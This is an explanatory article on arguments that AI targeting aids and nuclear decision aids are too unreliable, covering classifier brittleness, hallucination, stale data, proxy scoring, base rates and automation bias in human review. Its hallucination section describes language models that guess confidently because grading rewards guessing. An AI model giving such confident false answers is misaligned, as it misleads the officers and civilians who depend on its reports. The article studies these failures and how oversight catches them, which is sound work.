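# Unreliability arguments against AI in military targeting and nuclear command

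## What are AI targeting and nuclear decision aids, and what is the objection to them?

AI targeting aids are computer programs that help armed forces decide whom or what to attack. They search satellite images, drone video, phone records and intercepted messages for possible targets, then rank or summarise what they find for the officers who decide. Nuclear decision aids would do similar work for commanders who must judge whether a missile attack is under way and how to respond. Israel has used targeting software in Gaza, and the United States has used it in its 2026 war with Iran on a larger scale than it ever had before.

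Critics object that this software makes mistakes that are hard to foresee, that the people who check its output let mistakes through, and that a mistake in targeting or nuclear command can kill civilians or start a war. This objection would no longer apply if the software were reliable enough. It therefore differs from the moral objection to machines that kill, and from the fear of loss of control, in which a capable AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend and they cannot readily stop it.

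### The targeting cycle

Armed forces find and attack targets in a repeating series of steps called the targeting cycle, or the kill chain. National doctrines divide the cycle differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condense several published doctrines into four phases. Commanders first set the campaign's goals. Staff then identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. Next, a crew or a weapon locates the target and strikes it. Finally, analysts assess the damage. In practice these phases overlap and loop back. Blanchard and Bruun think using AI to set goals is still mostly an aspiration. In the other phases they describe current or near-future uses such as nominating and ranking targets, tracking them, suggesting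 weapons and estimating damage.

In July 2026, Airwars, a non-profit that studies civilian harm in war, published a more detailed account with the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Their interactive map, *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, splits the targeting cycle into six stages and follows an invented case through them, with technology that, according to its makers, advanced militaries already use.

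In this case, an army is watching a town across the border, using software that compares satellite images over time to detect changes. In a month, the software flags twelve sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army then tracks every phone that enters the centre. One phone sends a text, a language model translates it, and the words "launching soon" in the translation trigger an emergency procedure. The analyst on shift cannot read the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable.

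At the intelligence and identification stage, the software matches the phone to a 30-year-old man called Christo. A model has already scored residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the opposing army, based on call records, social media contacts and face-recognition cameras. Christo has a seven, the threshold for membership. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes some machine-translated posts, six calls to opposing soldiers in two weeks and three trips near a large base. Short of time, the analyst skips the rest and confirms the score.

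Command then sends a surveillance drone, and target selection begins. Object-recognition software labels four people loading trucks as military-aged males, based on their size and gait, and labels their cargo as large boxes or crates. The analyst infers that the cargo is linked to recent attacks and recommends a strike before the convoy leaves. The last two stages are the strike and the damage assessment. In *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге*, a summary of the map for a Russian security-news site, Antipov (2026) notes that jamming can degrade the neural networks that drones may use during an attack, and that software can also err when estimating the damage.

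By the end, the analyst has judged a translation, a score and a set of labels, but has barely looked at the underlying material. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, described the general pattern in Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* as several algorithms "chained together", each with its own flaws and each passing its output to the next.

An invented case can show how an error spreads, but it isn't evidence of how often this happens. Antipov explains that Airwars and AI Now chose fiction because real systems are secret. Even armed forces may lack the records. A US military spokesperson told Airwars and *The Independent* that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes. Antipov also cites a figure in the map, taken from a recent book on American military AI, that in some operations people took a direct part in only two of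 six stages, while one ran under partial supervision and the other three ran automatically.

### Classifiers, scoring models and language models

Christo's case involves several kinds of software, which fail in different ways. An image classifier labels parts of a picture, for example as "truck" or "person". The Pentagon's Project Maven, launched in 2017 to bring AI into targeting and logistics, concentrated on image classifiers at first. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a history of the project, described an early trial in Somalia to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The algorithms assessed each frame of drone video separately, so their labels flickered on and off, and analysts quickly stopped using them. After some adjustment, one algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had yet spotted.

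A scoring model takes records about a person and returns a number, such as Christo's seven. Its typical error is the false positive, such as a civilian wrongly flagged as a fighter. The model's precision is the share of flagged people who are fighters. Precision depends partly on the base rate, which is how common fighters are in the population being scored.

Language models are a type of foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. In targeting, language models translate intercepts, summarise reports and suggest courses of action. They can also hallucinate, producing fluent, confident statements that are false or have no basis in their sources. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) note in *Mind the Gap* that Lavender, a system Israel used to mark suspected fighters in Gaza, is not a foundation model, but they treat it as a precedent for what foundation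 models might do in the same role.

One product can combine these kinds. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, is Palantir's software for fusing intelligence data and proposing and managing targets. Manson says every US combatant command now uses it, and that in the Iran war it ran both computer vision and Claude, Anthropic's language model. A single accuracy figure for "military AI" therefore means little, because a translator's error rate can't be inferred from a tank detector's, even when their outputs appear on the same screen.

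### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Everything described so far is a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends, ranks or summarises for a person who makes the formal decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It doesn't have to contain any AI, and Blanchard and Bruun point out that some people count landmines as autonomous weapons.

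A Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows the difference. No operator controlled the drones, so once they were on their way, no one had a recommendation to approve or refuse. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), their training data had set them to seek fuel canisters, which were near a petrol station. One drone went off course and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing them.

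Blanchard and Bruun use this difference to separate two paths to harm. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. So the case against decision support, unlike the case against autonomous weapons, also has to show that the person fails as a safeguard.

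The boundary is less firm in use than on paper. The American Patriot missile system can fall on either side of it, depending on a setting. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. Khlaaf goes further and calls the separation "pretty superficial in practice", because a hurried operator may approve whatever appears. Her point holds to the extent that operators behave that way, which is an empirical question.

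Armed forces usually describe the safeguard as a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) urges the US Department of Defense to stop judging AI by this test and instead judge it by how much control people keep over the whole process, wherever they sit in it.

### Nuclear command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, links, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. Satellites and radars watch for launches, officers interpret the signals and pass an assessment upwards, and a leader may have only minutes to decide. There is wide agreement about the final decision, and in 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI systems should have no authority to launch nuclear weapons. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight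 won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that the human in the loop whom people picture is presumably someone like Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computerised warning of American missiles was false and chose not to alert his superiors. The harder question is about the information that reaches such a person, because a false warning or a confident summary of ambiguous signals could mislead a leader who keeps full authority over the launch.

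### The objection, step by step

The critics' reasoning can be set out in four numbered steps, of which the last is the conclusion:

1. The system makes errors that its makers and users cannot predict well.
2. The person who reviews its output does not reliably catch those errors.
3. An error that gets through can kill people who are not lawful targets, or can escalate a conflict, in the worst case to nuclear war.
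4. Armed forces should therefore bar the system from this work, or restrict it, until someone has shown that it is fit.

Premise 1 is stronger than the claim that all machines sometimes fail. Engineers can plan around a part that breaks at a known rate, but Blanchard and Bruun argue that AI fails in ways that users find highly unpredictable or can barely perceive, sometimes until serious harm is done. One reason is brittleness, a sharp loss of performance when conditions differ from those a system was trained or tested on. Conditions in war change constantly. The direct way to test the premise is to examine how these errors arise. The case against general-purpose models in defence and Anthropic's judgement that its own models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons also bear on it.

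Premise 2 rests largely on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it fails to flag, when other evidence should raise doubt. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper on autonomy in weapons by the policy group ARI, says that time pressure and machine speed turn "nominal supervision into rubber-stamping". Its conclusion may not apply where people must approve each action, because the paper is about a looser arrangement in which they supervise a system and can step in. Studies of how reviewers behave test the premise most directly. The reporting from Gaza and the Iran war, including the strike on a school in Minab, tests premises 1 and 2 together, since a bad recommendation does harm only if somebody acts on it.

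Few people dispute that a wrong strike can kill civilians, but premise 3's claim about escalation is contested. The special problems of nuclear command and the war games that researchers have run with language models both bear on that claim. Keating also recounts a September 2026 CNN report that, during the Iran war, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI. The intelligence report was false, and military planes were already in the air when someone caught the error. How the analyst had used the AI remains unknown. The episode lends some support to premise 3 and offers evidence both for and against premise 2.

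Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also depends on who carries the burden of proof. Khlaaf, a safety engineer by training, addresses this in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), where she says that defence procurement used to demand very high reliability and independent checks, whereas AI companies now often grade "their own homework". A defender of the software can answer that human analysts working without it also misidentify targets, and that a ban could leave civilians worse off. The conclusion therefore depends as much as premise 1 does on whether the systems are less accurate than people, and whether better models will close any gap. The limits that governments have adopted show how much of the conclusion they have accepted in practice.

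### Who makes the argument, and who answers it

Khlaaf is the most prominent technical critic. She worked on safety in nuclear, defence and aviation settings before a spell at OpenAI, and says current systems should be nowhere near targeting. Some AI researchers, including Timnit Gebru, formerly of Google, share her doubts about the industry's claims for its products. Human rights groups ask for the most, with more than 200 organisations, led by Access Now and Amnesty International, calling for an immediate halt to AI in the kill chain, according to Gadget Review's *200 Groups Demand Ban on AI in Military Kill Chains*. Arms-control specialists tend to worry about the pace of operations. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* weighs the military value of fast target selection against the danger that officers will rely on the system too much.

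The armed forces respond mainly to premise 2. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, says that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, and that AI helps them reach it in seconds rather than hours or days. Commanders in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* likewise distinguish software that supports the kill chain from software that controls it. Keating reports that Palantir responded to the Minab strike with upgrades meant to make its system re-check the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target.

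Sympathetic analysts also say that critics misdescribe how targeting is done. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that people are still in the loop in the Iran war and that their judgement remains central to targeting, though AI has changed how they exercise it. Others object to treating targeting as representative of military AI as a whole. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, covers maintenance schedules, training exercises and translation, and cites more than 200 use cases at the US Defense Logistics Agency alone.

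## How do these systems make mistakes?

Targeting software can go wrong in at least four ways. A classifier can fail in conditions that its training data left out. A language model can produce a statement with no basis in fact. A database can supply an outdated or wrong record as if it were accurate. And a scoring model can measure how much a person resembles a fighter, which doesn't establish that the person is one. These errors have different causes, so a fix for one may do nothing for the others. The number of errors that end up on a target list also depends on how rare real targets are.

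### Brittleness

Developers train an image classifier on pictures that people have labelled, adjusting it until its answers match the labels. Training can make the classifier rely on any feature that separates the labels, even one unrelated to the object. If that feature changes in the field, accuracy can fall sharply.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target-recognition program that failed when it was given data from a different sensor. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One, reports his account. The program had worked well with one sensor, which viewed the ground from the side and had only one surface-to-surface missile to find. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right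 perhaps 25% of the time, but it reported 90% confidence. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and found this more worrying than the low accuracy. He blamed the training data and didn't think the Air Force should give up on using AI to find targets.

The trial is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It tested one experimental program, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from Simpson's account which change made the program perform worse.

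*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tests neural networks on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network identified 96.8% of vehicles correctly in the kinds of scene it had trained on, but only 22.8% in new ones. Random guessing would score 2.5%. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained a network on the surrounding ground alone, it still scored 75.6% in familiar scenes and 6.9% in new ones, so the ground contained clues to the vehicle's type. Showing the network only the vehicle raised accuracy in new scenes to 30.8%, so misleading backgrounds explain part of the drop, but far from all of it.

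Shaya also varied the radar's downward angle. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83–89% at that angle. Average accuracy fell to 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. A change of angle can therefore reduce accuracy about as much as the Air Force saw, at least with radar.

Adding training images for only some vehicles can make a network worse at recognising the others. When Shaya's network had images of most vehicles at the test angle, it identified only 9.0% of the few without them at a 45-degree gap between training and test angles, compared with 22.4% when it had no images of any vehicle at the test angle. It mostly mistook those few for vehicles it had seen at that angle. By the same mechanism, an army that updates its image library for common vehicles could make its software worse at recognising rare ones.

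Camouflage causes similar problems. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, a study from the Dutch defence research organisation TNO, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles. It performed substantially worse on vehicles under branches, netting or multispectral camouflage, which hides them from several kinds of sensor. The researchers then used image generators to add camouflage to the training photographs. On a standard 100-point detection score, this recovered 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. It recovered only 4.4 points for multispectral camouflage, which was harder to imitate even after they tuned the generator on real examples.

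Engineers can therefore reduce brittleness when they know what change to expect. In war, the enemy has a reason to choose changes that engineers don't expect, and pictures of enemy equipment are scarce. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote a report on autonomous systems for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls their failures "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". That is a little too strong for the cases here, because it was predictable that new scenery and new angles would cause problems. It is hard to foresee how much performance will drop, and when. Khlaaf and colleagues also overstate the point when they write that deep neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data. Shaya's network did about nine times better than chance in new scenes, though no commander would want to rely on it.

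### Hallucination

Researchers understand fairly well why language models make up facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, traces the problem to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns that recur constantly. But the model has little to go on for a fact that follows no pattern, such as a stranger's birthday, if the text mentions it once or never. It can still produce a date that looks right.

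The paper makes this precise by turning the model into a classifier. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it assigns it a high enough probability. Then:

share of false outputs ≥ 2 × share of statements misclassified − correction terms

The corrections are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, and when the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. As a rule of thumb from a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Intelligence work is full of such one-off facts, like who was using a particular house last week.

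The second stage is supposed to remove these errors, and could do so by teaching the model to say "I don't know". But most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so guessing scores higher on average than declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on a test of factual questions. One answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined the remaining 1%. The other answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put the first model on top, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

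Kalai and colleagues propose to penalise wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns it p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%.

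Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inherent. Heidy Khlaaf told Hendrix, Jahangir and Lennett for *Key Questions on the Role of Technology* (2026) that it is "an inherent property of these models given their probabilistic nature". Kalai and colleagues argue that it is inevitable only in models that have just finished pretraining. They give the example of a program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise says "I don't know", which would never hallucinate. The later version of their paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), describes hallucination as a product of training and grading, and notes that rates have fallen substantially since early models.

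The dispute is partly about how many right answers are lost in reducing wrong ones. In the *Nature* paper, the researchers had each model answer a question twice, compare its answers and decline if they disagreed. With GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, explain why filtering out a model's wrong answers can also remove many correct ones. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy on average. One that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help identify the wrong answers. In a simulation based on published results, they found that cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. With the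 best ability to separate right from wrong answers that they found in the literature, about 28% of the correct answers would still be discarded. They suspect that this limit is fundamental, but haven't proved it.

Khlaaf is right that getting rid of hallucinations requires giving something up, but calling them "inherent" goes too far, because a buyer can accept more unanswered questions in return for fewer false answers. That trade-off seems good for a list of people to attack. It is less clearly good for a warning system, where failing to answer can also be dangerous.

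Most of this research tests a model's recall of obscure facts without access to outside sources. A military language model more often translates or summarises documents it is given, and the typical hallucination in those tasks contradicts the document. Searching for more documents can supply a missing fact, but it may not stop a model from misreading the ones it has. Hallucinations have also occurred in targeting trials, as the title of TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* indicates.

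### Stale and wrong data

Software can also mislead its user by accurately processing a record that is wrong. Suppose a database lists a building as a barracks, but the army has moved out, a clinic has moved in, and nobody has updated the entry. A targeting program displays the entry beside this morning's satellite image. A classifier correctly confirms that a building stands at those coordinates, and a language model accurately summarises the file. No component has malfunctioned, and a high confidence score from any of them would not show that the entry is still correct.

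Sometimes the correct information exists but doesn't reach the people choosing targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the US military missed a note identifying one of its targets in Iran as a school, and its ageing data systems lagged far behind its newer AI. Some targeting experts think more automation would help. Software could compare each proposed target with a public service such as Google Maps and flag any mismatch for a person to review. This check would cost little and would address the cause of the error more directly than a better image classifier would, though it would still miss a clinic that wasn't on the map.

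Errors can enter in other ways too. Khlaaf and colleagues point to Primer Technologies, a defence contractor that advertised software for generating targeting reports from open sources, which are notorious for misinformation. Training data also goes out of date, and *The Battle with Data*, from Marine Corps University Press, advises military planners to track how current a system's training is. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, another expert Hendrix and colleagues consulted, asks whether AI should assess the results of strikes, as it reportedly does in Iran. If it wrongly marks a site as still active and that assessment goes into the database, the next round of targeting starts from the mistake.

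### Proxy labels

No sensor can detect whether someone belongs to an armed group, so a scoring model has to rely on recorded data such as calls, contacts and journeys. Developers can train the model on people whom analysts already believe to be fighters. It then scores everyone else by how closely their records resemble those examples. Resemblance to suspected fighters becomes a proxy label, a measurable substitute for being a fighter.

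In the invented Airwars case, Christo's calls and journeys fit a soldier, but they also fit a soldier's brother or a man who delivers bread to the base. Better records wouldn't necessarily tell them apart, since the brother really did make the calls. Proxies like these can mislead even when conditions are familiar and every record is correct, unlike brittleness, which appears when conditions change.

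The source of the data can make a proxy less accurate. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* warns of weapons that combine military data with biometric, social-media and commercial data. Khlaaf and colleagues note that companies gather much personal data to target advertisements. Data gathered for that purpose may be a poor guide to whether someone belongs to an army.

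Proxy labels also make a model hard to test. If analysts wrongly suspected some of the people in the training examples, the model learns to repeat their mistakes. A test scored against the same analysts' labels counts those mistakes as successes, so it measures how often the model agrees with the analysts without showing how often they were right.

Human analysts also rely on proxies. A high score can be a sensible reason to look at someone more closely, but it is a mistake to treat the score as an identification.

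### Base rates and the meaning of "90% accurate"

Even a good classifier can produce a bad list if fighters are rare. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, shows why. It gives the probability that a flagged person is a fighter, which is the precision of the list:

precision = (share of fighters flagged × base rate) ÷ [(share of fighters flagged × base rate) + (share of civilians flagged × (1 − base rate))]

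A classifier that is usually right can still flag mostly civilians when fighters are a small share of the population. In an invented population of 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 are fighters, and a classifier correctly identifies 90% of fighters and 90% of civilians. It flags 27,000 fighters, but it also flags 10% of the 970,000 civilians, or 97,000 people. Civilians therefore make up about 78% of the 124,000 people on the list.

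The same classifier does much better or worse in other invented populations of the same size:

| Base rate of fighters | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 50,000 | 90% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 90,000 | 50% |
| 3% | 27,000 | 97,000 | 22% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 99,000 | 8% |

To reach 90% precision at the 3% base rate while still finding 27,000 fighters, the classifier could wrongly flag at most 3,000 civilians, or about 0.3% of all civilians. Its error rate on civilians would have to fall to roughly a thirtieth of what it was.

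Armed forces can reply that they combine several sources and don't attack everyone a program flags. Combining sources can help a great deal. If a second test is also right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the first's, running it on the 124,000 flagged people leaves 24,300 fighters and 9,700 civilians, a precision of about 71%. But the errors may well not be independent. A second model that uses the same phone records will probably flag the soldier's brother again.

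"90% accurate" is therefore meaningless unless the reader knows what was measured. The classifier in the example correctly classifies 90% of the whole population, but only 22% of the people on its list are fighters. A program that flagged nobody would correctly classify 97% of the population and find no fighters. The 90% in the Air Force trial was the program's own confidence, and Shaya's 96.8% applied only to familiar scenes. Khlaaf's remark to Hendrix and colleagues that generative AI is often only 50% accurate needs the same scrutiny, because a model's score depends heavily on which questions it gets and whether it may decline to answer. The error rate reported for Lavender in Gaza and the comparisons between Maven and human analysts also need this scrutiny.

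## Does a human check catch the mistakes?

A human check catches some of a machine's mistakes but misses many others, even when the correct information is on the same screen. One reason is automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice without checking it or despite evidence against it, as when an officer approves a strike on a house because software wrongly lists it as a command post. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when the officer misses a school next door that the software didn't mark. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, links automation bias to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

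### The flight-simulator experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias in flight simulators in the 1990s, and researchers on military AI still build on their work. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. The students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. They also pressed a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

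Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. On average, they believed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%, so a belief that it was infallible doesn't explain why they followed it. Students who felt that they could leave responsibility to the aid made more errors of both types.

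Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) argued that the results should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 without it, because it helped them with the 88 routine events. Skitka's figures allow a rough estimate of how often an aid can fail before it does more harm than good. The aid added about 0.13 correct responses per routine event and subtracted about 0.52 each time it failed. If students had kept relying on it to the same degree, it would have made them less accurate overall once it failed on more than about one event in five. This estimate treats all errors as equally serious, but missing a target and striking a family are not.

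Experience doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits through similar scenarios.

The pilots also made errors of both types, and some later remembered seeing cues that had never appeared. So a reviewer can honestly report checking something that was never on the screen.

### Why vigilance falls as machines improve

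People tend to check a machine less as it becomes more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who checks everything soon finds a mistake if the software is wrong one time in ten, and learns that checking is worthwhile, but may check for days and find nothing if it is wrong one time in a thousand.

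Skills also fade with disuse. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who spent decades working on the Patriot air-defence system, explains in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) that operators who only monitor a machine are slower to notice problems and to take back control. He quotes a general who described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

An invented example shows how much a reviewer's attention matters. Software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the errors lets 50 through, and a hurried one who catches a tenth lets 90 through. If reviewers never reject a correct recommendation, the results are:

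| Review | Errors caught | Errors let through | Share of approved recommendations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| One hurried reviewer | 10 | 90 | 9.1% |
| One careful reviewer | 50 | 50 | 5.3% |
| Two careful reviewers whose mistakes are independent | 75 | 25 | 2.7% |

Hurried review is barely better than none, but careful review takes time. One person could review all 1,000 recommendations in under six hours at 20 seconds each, the review time reporters have described in Gaza, but would need about 167 hours at ten minutes each. Faster software also makes more recommendations. If it made 4,000 with the same error rate, a reviewer who caught half of the errors would still miss 200.

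Better software can let more errors through, but only if the reviewer's attention drops far enough. Suppose an upgrade cuts the errors from 100 to 60, but the careful reviewer now catches only a tenth of them. Then 54 get through, up from 50. If the upgrade cuts the errors to 20, fewer get through than before even if the reviewer catches none.

### Experiments with military tasks

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, judging by features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human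 analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether participants heard that its source had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, while more knowledge teaches them its limits. However, changing an answer isn't always a mistake, because some of the advice was right. A more direct result concerns people who scored below 60% in the practice rounds. As their background in AI increased, the share of their changes that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.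 (The study appeared in a journal in 2024.)

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group. Both figures include trials in which the AI was right and so couldn't mislead anyone. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers estimate rates of 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

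The cadets' result is good news for armed forces, but it probably understates the risk in real operations. The AI's advice was right or wrong at random, so the cadets never saw the long record of success that makes people stop checking. The experiment also couldn't detect errors of omission. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove military training explains the difference between the cadets and the public, because they surveyed the public in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the cadets also knew more about AI.

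Supporters of decision aids point out that people can also trust algorithms too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that this was much more common than following wrong advice. Those figures are probably too high. The researchers say they looked at trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their total of 516 cadet trials is too large for that. There were 236 cadets with five easier rounds each and AI advice in about 44% of rounds, which would produce about 520 trials whether or not the AI agreed with them. The study therefore seems to count cadets as rejecting correct advice even when they were right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer.

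People have wrongly overruled machines. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Ding (2024) puts more of the blame on how officials and contractors had developed the software. Overruling a machine can also prevent a disaster, as when Stanislav Petrov dismissed a false missile warning in 1983.

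### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The cases are much better evidence of how crews supervise a machine they have learned to trust than of how modern AI goes wrong, because the Patriot classified targets by programmed rules.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Its flight path matched the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew saw a symbol for such a missile heading straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which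 a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. Both men in the Tornado died. Had the crew waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The inquiry found many causes. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The missile criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have. Training had taught the crew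 to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. In Hawley's account, this safeguard failed when electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the non-existent missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot. The officer was in the loop, but he had either not known or not remembered that his order would authorise an attack.

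An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because it judged that he had enough information to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias. His earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), traces the shootdowns to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training never covered this. The Army board also criticised training that relied on "rote drills" and concluded that the Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited preparation. Ding disputes how much a better Army culture could have achieved, and blames a disconnect between the soldiers who used the system and the contractors who wrote its software.

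The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, blamed poor IFF, weak links between air-defence systems and the Patriot's largely automatic operation. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while the Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very low rate of misclassification could lead to a shootdown. The Patriots stopped at least eight of the nine missiles, and the board judged their missile defence a substantial success. But two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units (18%) hit friendly aircraft.

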